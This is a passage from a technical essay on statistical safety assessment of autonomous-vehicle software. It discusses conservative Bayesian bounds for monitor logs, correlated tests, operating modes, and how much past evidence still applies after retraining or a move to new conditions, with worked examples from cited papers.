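Suppose the monitor makes 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then raises a false alarm. Before the false alarm, there is 95% confidence that the monitor's failure probability is below about 1.098 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1% above the goal. The table shows the results of the theorems' formulas after the false alarm.

| Analysis | Confidence just after the failure | Further successes needed to return to 95% |
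|---|---|---|
| Types unknown, either limit | 94.96% | 9 billion |
| Types known, separate limits | 0.02% | 14 trillion |
| Types known, joint limit | 0% | no number is enough |

Salako and Muhammad put the second requirement at about 10¹³, three orders of magnitude larger than the first. If the monitor makes ten decisions a second, 1,000 cars driving day and night would take almost three years to record the original successes. They would then need another 11 days according to the analyses without types, or 44 years according to the analysis with types and separate limits.

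If the log doesn't record the failure's type, the failure hardly changes the assessor's confidence, because the good and bad monitors in the worst prior have almost the same total failure probability.

With types, the worst prior can give them different habits. The good monitor almost never raises a false alarm, so nearly all its failures are misses, while nearly all the bad monitor's failures are false alarms. The observed false alarm is then about 110,000 times as likely to come from the bad monitor:

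1.098 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 110,000.

Further successes make up for this very slowly, because the total failure probabilities differ by less than 1%. The odds in favour of the good monitor double once every 830 billion successes, and they have to double almost 17 times.

If the assessor has stated only a joint limit, the good monitor could be one that never raises false alarms. A single false alarm rules out that possibility, and no later success can restore it. Having a separate limit matters much more than its exact value, since raising both limits from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would reduce the 14 trillion successes only to about 6 trillion.

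The thousandfold difference comes from an extreme case. A monitor that only just met the goal would be expected to fail 98 times in 9 × 10¹¹ decisions, so a record without failures would be very surprising. If the failure came after a billion successes instead, the same formulas would require about 15 billion more successes without types and 18 billion with them. Salako and Muhammad adapted their illustrative targets from a study of deaths per mile. They did not derive them from a safety standard or relate them to how often a wrong decision causes harm.

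Even so, the example shows why the ground truth matters. One reconstructed intervention could determine whether the assessor has 95% confidence or almost none.

### Why ignoring detail is not conservative

CBI is a worst-case method, but it gives the lowest confidence only for the evidence and statistical model that the assessor puts into it. An assessor who doesn't have the failure types can't rely on CBI to cover the missing information, because more detailed evidence can give lower confidence.

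Suppose 900 of 1,000 monitors are good and fail once in 10,000 decisions, always by missing a danger. The other 100 are bad and fail once in 1,000, always by raising a false alarm. As with the farm vehicles, a monitor that gets through 830 decisions without failing has a 95% chance of being good. If an assessor then learns only that it has failed, the chance falls to about two thirds. A miss would show that the monitor is good, and a false alarm would show that it is bad. The two-thirds figure is a weighted average of the chances in these two cases, 100% and 0%, so it cannot be lower than both.

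The same holds for every prior. The lowest confidence from a log without types is therefore at least as high as the lowest confidence over all the ways the failures could divide into types:

lowest confidence without types ≥ lowest confidence over all possible divisions.

Salako and Muhammad fix this by using the right-hand side. For every possible split of the failures into false alarms and misses, the assessor calculates the result that takes failure types into account, then reports the lowest result. Two failures could be two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

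This repair makes the claim safe but can make it much harder to support. If two failures follow the 9 × 10¹¹ successes, the formulas with separate limits require about 28 trillion more successes when the failures are of the same type, but only 12 trillion when they are of different types. An assessor who does not know the types has to assume that 28 trillion are needed. Recording the types could therefore reduce the further evidence needed by more than half.

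A record with one miss and one false alarm even requires slightly less than a record with a single false alarm, because the miss is evidence against the possibility that the monitor is a bad one that fails almost entirely through false alarms. This difference arises because the worst-case priors change with the record, and it does not mean that a second failure makes the monitor safer.

### When decisions are not independent

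All of these calculations treat each decision as an independent trial, but the four records in the table describe almost the same scene. At ten decisions a second, 50,000 decisions amount to 83 minutes of driving. If those minutes contained 400 separate encounters and the monitor handled all of them correctly, the 3/p rule would support a claim that it fails in fewer than 0.75% of encounters. Treating the decisions as independent would suggest that it fails in fewer than 0.006% of decisions.

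Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model with two unknown quantities. One is x, the probability that a test fails. The other is λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. The probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

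If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the probability of passing every test is 1 − x however long the run is. A system with x = 10⁻⁴ then has a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests in a row. If its tests were independent, the chance would be practically zero.

In Salako and Zhao's first example, the assessor is 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to show that it is below 10⁻⁴. The table applies their formula, with a 1% prior probability that the tests are positively correlated. In the last column, the assessor is instead 75% confident that the failure probability is zero.

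| Failure-free tests | Independence assumed | 1% doubt about independence | 1% doubt, possibly perfect system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 500,000 | almost 100% | 34% | 98.7% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

With the 1% doubt, confidence first rises and then collapses, even though no test fails. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ can be expected to fail ten times in a million tests. As tests accumulate, a failure-free record therefore becomes very unlikely for that system, but it stays likely for a worse system whose tests all give the same result.

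In practice, such a run could occur because all the test cases were easy, or because the testers' method for detecting failures did not work. More tests of the same kind cannot rule out these explanations. Allowing for the possibility that the system is perfect prevents the collapse, because a perfect system would also pass any number of tests. Even then, confidence never exceeds 98.7%, because the tests cannot distinguish perfection from perfect correlation.

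The collapse depends on an artificial prior, which puts the whole 75% at exactly 10⁻⁵. A real system that passed a million tests would probably have a much lower failure probability, but an assessor can rely on this only with supporting evidence from before the tests. Small doubts can also have a large effect before the collapse. In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, after 100,000 tests without a failure, a doubt of about 0.3% raises the assessor's 99% upper confidence bound on the failure probability from 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ to about 0.1.

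A few failures can help in the long run, because a mixture of successes and failures rules out λ = 1, which would make every result the same. Confidence can then approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of successes needed. But if the failures are isolated and the assessor's prior belief in positive correlation is at least as strong as the prior belief that the system meets its goal, confidence is zero however many successes follow.

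Salako and Muhammad did a similar calculation for their monitor, using a model in which the chances of a correct decision, a false alarm and a miss depend on the previous decision. If no failures occur, confidence again rises at first and later falls towards zero. The more confident the assessor is in independence and in the monitor, the longer the result stays close to what it would be if the decisions were independent. Assessors can therefore use such a calculation to check how long a record can be before they can no longer safely treat its decisions as independent.

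### The same miles in different conditions

The risk also depends on where the car drives. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) compares a model that treats all miles alike with one that has a separate accident probability for each operating mode, such as motorway driving or city driving in rain. The second model also updates its estimate of how often each mode occurs.

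In his contrived example, five cars drive 500 miles in total without an accident. The table shows the model's averages before and after these miles.

| Operating mode | Share of miles, before → after | Accident probability per mile, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% → 22.8% | 0.0066 → 0.0047 |
| 2 | 10% → 22.2% | 0.0025 → 0.0022 |
| 3 | 40% → 24.8% | 0.0013 → 0.0012 |
| 4 | 30% → 17.7% | 0.0020 → 0.0019 |
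| 5 | 10% → 12.5% | 0.0025 → 0.0021 |
| All, weighted by share | | 0.0023 → 0.0025 |

Every mode now looks safer, but the overall accident probability has risen by about 7% because the cars spent more time than expected in mode 1, the most dangerous one. This raised that mode's predicted share of future driving. With the original shares, the overall probability would have fallen to about 0.0020.

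A model that treats all miles alike counts the same record only as good news:

| Claim about the accident probability per mile | Confidence before driving | After, without modes | After, with modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.001 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| At most 0.002 | 41.2% | 56.0% | 36.1% |
| At most 0.003 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 76.3% |

Popov also finds that CBI without operating modes can be too optimistic. His CBI results for the last two claims, 53.6% and 92.6%, look too high. The second exceeds the 91.2% from a complete prior, which cannot happen if CBI uses correct information about that prior. The calculation assigns prior confidences of 41.2% and 82.1% to an accident probability of 0.001, although they apply only to 0.002 and 0.003 respectively. With this corrected, CBI gives 41.2% and 82.1%. Both are still higher than the results with modes, so Popov's conclusion holds.

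The higher estimate is reasonable if customers' trips put the cars in mode 1 so often. If testers chose difficult roads on purpose, those miles are weak evidence about future use, and the assessor should keep the original shares. The assessor can do either calculation from a log that records the mode of every mile, but not from a total of 500 miles alone.

Popov's model also assumes that safe driving in one mode provides no evidence about the others. That may be too strict, because the same fault could cause accidents in several modes. Popov points out that treating all miles alike assumes the opposite, that a mile in one mode is equally good evidence about every mode. Safe driving in one mode probably provides some evidence about the others, but less than it does about its own, and he suggests modelling this dependence explicitly.

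Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI would have been conservative in Popov's comparison if it had included the operating modes. As with failure types, they argue, the worst-case guarantee does not cover evidence that the assessor left out. Their own monitor assessment avoids mixing modes by using decisions from only one set of conditions. The resulting claim covers only those conditions, so each further set needs its own record or an argument that the existing one applies. The results also hold only between significant software updates.

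## Retrained and relocated cars: how much past evidence survives a change

The calculations from the monitor's log hold only while the car and its surroundings stay the same, but developers often retrain driving software, and companies move cars to new cities. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, the safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. They object that a record from a slightly different situation is still relevant, though less so, and that the hard part is working out how much less.

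### A safer controller in a less safe car

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested what happens when developers retrain a controller and leave its monitor unchanged. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning drove a car in the simulator CARLA. The monitor was conventional software that used a LiDAR to estimate the distance and closing speed of objects ahead, and it braked if the car got too close to stop in time.

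The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The simulator then replayed the drive with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the same hazard. Coverage is the share of these crashes that the monitor prevented. The table averages the results over the four levels of traffic.

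| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.17 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the car came to crash 31% less often with the controller alone, but 13% more often with the monitor added. Engineers who measured the monitor's coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still applied at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, when the actual rate was 0.174.

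If nearly every drive ended in a crash, each coverage figure has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so chance cannot explain the fall from 75% to 58%. The 13% rise in crashes is less certain because its sampling error is about 5 percentage points, even if the drives are independent.

Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. Even the stage 5 controller crashed every 2.4 kilometres on its own. The monitor also could not cause crashes in the replay. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of time steps, or one every 10 to 25 seconds on average at ten steps a second. Braking that often on a real road could cause rear-end collisions.

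### Why coverage depends on the controller

A monitor's coverage is an average over the hazards its controller creates. Suppose a monitor prevents every collision with stationary obstacles but only half of those with crossing vehicles.

| Per 1,000 trips | Old controller | Retrained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards from stationary obstacles | 8 | 2 |
| Hazards from crossing vehicles | 2 | 3 |
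| All hazards | 10 | 5 |
| Coverage | 90% | 70% |
| Accidents | 1 | 1.5 |

The old controller creates 0.01 hazards per trip, and 90% coverage leaves 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 accidents per trip. The retrained one creates only 0.005 hazards per trip, but 70% coverage leaves 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.0015 accidents per trip.

Coverage can fall without making the car less safe. If the retrained controller still created two hazards from crossing vehicles, coverage would fall to 75%, but the car would still have one accident per 1,000 trips. The car becomes less safe only if retraining adds hazards that the monitor handles badly. This must have happened in the simulation, because the crashes that the monitor failed to prevent rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. The published results give only totals, so they don't show what kind of crashes these were.

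Engineers would like to test the monitor separately because it takes much less driving. By the 3/p rule, they would need 3 million trips without an accident to show directly that a car has fewer than one accident in a million trips. Alternatively, 3,000 trips without a hazard and 3,000 hazards without a miss would support a hazard rate and a miss rate each below one in 1,000, which multiply to one in a million. Terrosi and colleagues call this solution illusory for a controller that keeps changing, because each update makes the monitor's coverage figure out of date. They conclude that engineers must assess the controller and monitor together after every change. This takes longer as the controller improves. Collecting 3,000 hazards takes 300,000 trips at 0.01 hazards per trip and 600,000 at 0.005.

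Engineers could save some of this work by measuring coverage separately for each kind of hazard, as the underwater researchers did when they estimated errors cell by cell. After retraining, they would only have to count how often each kind occurs. In the example, 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.5 gives the correct 1.5 accidents. This works only if the monitor's coverage within each kind stays the same, which it would not if the retrained controller approached crossing vehicles faster.

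### Renewing the safety case

Some monitors are trained for one particular network. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues built one for a road-sign classifier. They added haze and blur of different strengths to photographs and measured the classifier's accuracy at each combination. In their example, the car drives normally if accuracy is above 70%, slows down between 40% and 70%, and stops driving itself below 40%. They then trained a second network, the monitor, to tell from an image which of these ranges applies. Retraining the classifier may lower its accuracy in a given haze from 75% to 65%, but the monitor would still allow normal driving. After retraining, developers would therefore have to measure the accuracies again and train a new monitor.

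*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process for updating the whole safety case without starting again. Developers first build monitors for the assumptions in the safety case. In one example, a classifier is right 87% of the time and meets a certain kind of object once in 10 hours, so it misclassifies one every 77 hours. If such objects start to appear every 2 hours, it will misclassify one every 15 hours, although the classifier has not changed. A monitor that counts the classifier's detections would reveal most of this increase and prompt a review.

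Experts then decide whether to restrict where the system operates or to retrain it. If they retrain it, they recreate the monitors and repeat only the affected parts of the assurance work. The idea of repeating only some parts comes from transfer learning, in which developers freeze some layers of a network and retrain the others. Evidence about the old training data might then remain valid. But freezing a layer does not preserve the network's behaviour, because the layer's outputs pass through retrained layers. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partly assuring incrementally trained networks.

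### From winter to summer

When the car stays the same and only its surroundings change, the old record is easier to use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city in winter without a failure and will now drive there in summer. Let X₁ and X₂ be its unknown probabilities of failure per scenario in winter and summer. The assessor states three beliefs:

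- P(X₁ ≤ 10⁻⁴) = 0.8
- P(X₂ ≤ 10⁻⁴) = 0.8
- P(X₂ ≤ X₁) = 0.9, which means 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter.

The aim is to show that X₂ is at most 10⁻³. After n₁ winter scenarios and n₂ summer scenarios without a failure, the probability of the record is

L = (1 − X₁)^n₁ × (1 − X₂)^n₂.

The posterior confidence that X₂ ≤ 10⁻³ is the total of L over the cases where this holds, weighted by prior probability, divided by the same weighted total over all cases. Conservative Bayesian inference again gives the lowest posterior confidence consistent with the stated beliefs. Each prior here is a joint distribution over both failure probabilities, so the winter record can affect confidence in the claim about summer.

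Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and the gains level off. The inputs are illustrative and do not come from a real car. The paper refers readers to earlier work for the proof.

That earlier work includes a formula by Salako and colleagues for the same three constraints. The table represents the formula's worst-case prior as 1,000 imaginary cars.

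| Cars | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability | Cars left after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 621 |
| 100 | 0 | just over 10⁻³ | 82 |
| 100 | just over 10⁻³ | just over 10⁻³ | 30 |
| 100 | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0 |

Of the 733 cars left, 621 meet the summer requirement, so the confidence is 84.7%. This prior fits all three beliefs, so the published 89.9% cannot be a guaranteed minimum. The published 84.4% also looks too high, because the formula for the summer record alone gives 82.7%. By this calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios are worth 163 summer ones, which is not far from the published exchange rate of 120.

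### How sure must "no worse" be?

The same formula shows how much depends on the 90%. The table keeps the record of 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios.

| Confidence that summer is no worse | Confidence that the car meets the summer requirement | Summer scenarios that the winter record replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80.7% | none |
| 90% | 84.7% | 163 |
| 95% | 88.5% | 531 |
| 100% | 92.2% | 1,000 |

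Going from 90% to 95% more than triples the value of the winter record. Below about 87.5%, the record lowers the guaranteed confidence, because it rules out the cars that fail in winter but are good in summer. The assessor can't avoid this by ignoring the winter record, because leaving out evidence is not conservative, as we saw with the monitor's log.

More winter driving helps only up to a point. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no worse in summer than in winter, the winter record helps most after about 2,200 scenarios, when it replaces about 260 summer ones. After about 5,600, it replaces none. A very long record without failures suggests that the car never fails in winter, but under the assessor's stated beliefs such a car could still be bad in summer. Salako and colleagues found the same effect for a car that moves between cities. Their assessor is 90% confident that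 the death rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per mile in each city, and wants 95% confidence that the rate in the second city is below 10⁻⁸. Without a record from elsewhere, the car must drive 75 million miles in the second city without a death. If the assessor is 95% confident that the car is no worse there than in the first city, their formula reduces this to 51 million miles after 75 million in the first city, and at best to about 17 million.

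Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base their 90% on weather and traffic, with adverse scenarios making up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer. Suppose the car fails in one in 1,000 adverse scenarios and one in 10,000 others. Its failure probability is then

winter: 0.14 × 10⁻³ + 0.86 × 10⁻⁴ = 2.26 × 10⁻⁴

summer: 0.09 × 10⁻³ + 0.91 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.81 × 10⁻⁴.

This comparison assumes that the failure rate within each type of scenario stays the same. If low sun or extra cyclists double the rate in ordinary summer scenarios, the summer figure becomes 2.72 × 10⁻⁴, and summer is worse. The shares of adverse scenarios, 14% and 9%, support "no worse", but setting the confidence at 90% on that basis is a judgement.

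For a software update, Salako and colleagues would base the confidence on how often similar changes have reduced safety. In the CARLA study, one of the four steps between training stages made the car with its monitor less safe. Four steps are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the 75% confidence they suggest would be too low for the old record to help in the winter example.

Regulators already use less precise versions of this argument. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, cite the US rule that a new medical device can be approved more simply if it is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and a French requirement that changes to a railway leave it at least as safe as before. They show how little such a claim proves without new tests. If the old system's failure probability is exactly p and the assessor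 has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the new system's expected failure probability can be as high as

1 − c(1 − p).

With p = 10⁻⁴ and c = 0.9, this is about 0.1, because the remaining 10% could be a system that always fails.

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one still cannot treat it as another copy of the old one. Suppose the old system has a 50% chance of being perfect and a 50% chance of failing on average once in 1,000 demands. If the assessor used these figures for the new system, and it then handled 10,000 demands without a failure, they would expect a failure probability of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ per demand. But the new system might instead have a 50% chance of being perfect and a 50% chance of failing on average once in 10,000 demands. It would then be better than the old one, but its fault would be harder to detect by testing, and the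 expected failure probability after the same tests would be 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, about 600 times higher.

### Does the scenario set represent real use?

The winter and summer scenarios count as evidence only if they resemble the driving that the car will do. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to measure this. They divide driving into categories, such as "rain, city, night, heavy traffic, slow", and compare each category's share of the scenario set, πᵢ, with its share of real use, θᵢ:

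distance = ½ × (|π₁ − θ₁| + |π₂ − θ₂| + …).

A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the two have no category in common. Nobody knows the real shares exactly, so the method estimates them by combining recorded driving with a prior. It gives the prior a range of weights, from 5 to 20 observations in the example, and reports the distance as an interval.

The example uses five factors with two values each, giving 32 categories, and a synthetic set of 1,600 scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a distance of 0.0011 to 0.0045 and conclude that the set is highly representative. But they had deliberately included extra bad weather, night driving and heavy traffic. The distance between the set and the assumed pattern of use, calculated from their stated frequencies and weights, is about 0.11. The reported distance is also proportional to the prior's share of the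 combined data, as it would be if the "recorded driving" had the same counts as the scenario set. In that case, the example mostly compares the set with itself. The researchers warn that using the same data for both sides can hide shared biases, and they plan to address this in future work.

If the failure rate within each category is the same in the tests as in use, the overall failure probability in use can exceed the tested one by as much as the distance. A distance of 0.0045 is therefore too large by itself to support the summer claim of 10⁻³. Adding hard scenarios to the tests can still be useful if engineers weight the results by how often each category occurs in use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that neither testing by scenarios nor testing by miles is always better.

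The researchers want to use this measure to support the confidence in "no worse". It can show how much winter and summer differ, but not which is more dangerous, because the distance between them is the same in both directions. The assessor also needs to know which categories became more common and how often the car fails in them.

### Which parts of a proof remain valid

A proof remains valid over time, but after a change it may no longer apply to the car's network or environment. How much of it engineers can reuse depends on its assumptions about both.

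| Proof | After retraining | After a move |
|---|---|---|
| A network has a stated property, as with ACAS Xu | Engineers verify the new network against the same property | The proof holds, but may not cover the new inputs |
| A network steers a vehicle safely, as with the racing car | Engineers repeat the proof with the same vehicle model | Engineers repeat it if the track or the vehicle's motion differs |
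| A set of actions is safe, as with ModelPlex | The proof holds for any controller | The proof holds if the motion still fits the model |
| A small module obeys safety rules, as with FEARL | The proof holds if only the large controller changes | The proof holds, but the sensors need new evidence |

A property proved for a network can sometimes survive retraining if it was proved with a margin. Suppose engineers have proved that the correct advisory's score beats every other score by at least 0.3 throughout a region of inputs. If retraining changes each score by at most 0.1, the correct advisory still wins by at least 0.1, and the property holds. But engineers would have to prove the 0.1 limit over the whole region, because testing it at some points would leave the other points unchecked, just as testing the network does.

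Proofs that cover every controller are the best protection against the effect in the CARLA study. A ModelPlex monitor rejects every command that is unsafe under its model, whichever network issued it, so retraining can't reduce its coverage of modelled hazards. Retraining could still lead the car more often into situations the model leaves out, such as those where the car's sensors fail.

Such proofs can also make it easier to move cars to a new city. The formula for the safe distance of ground robots includes braking power as a variable, so for a city with wetter roads engineers can use 3 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² without a new proof. They still need evidence that the brakes achieve 3 m/s² there.

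The racing car lacked such evidence. In theory, its proof applied to any hallway with the right dimensions, but the verified networks crashed far more often when the hallway's reflective surfaces were uncovered.
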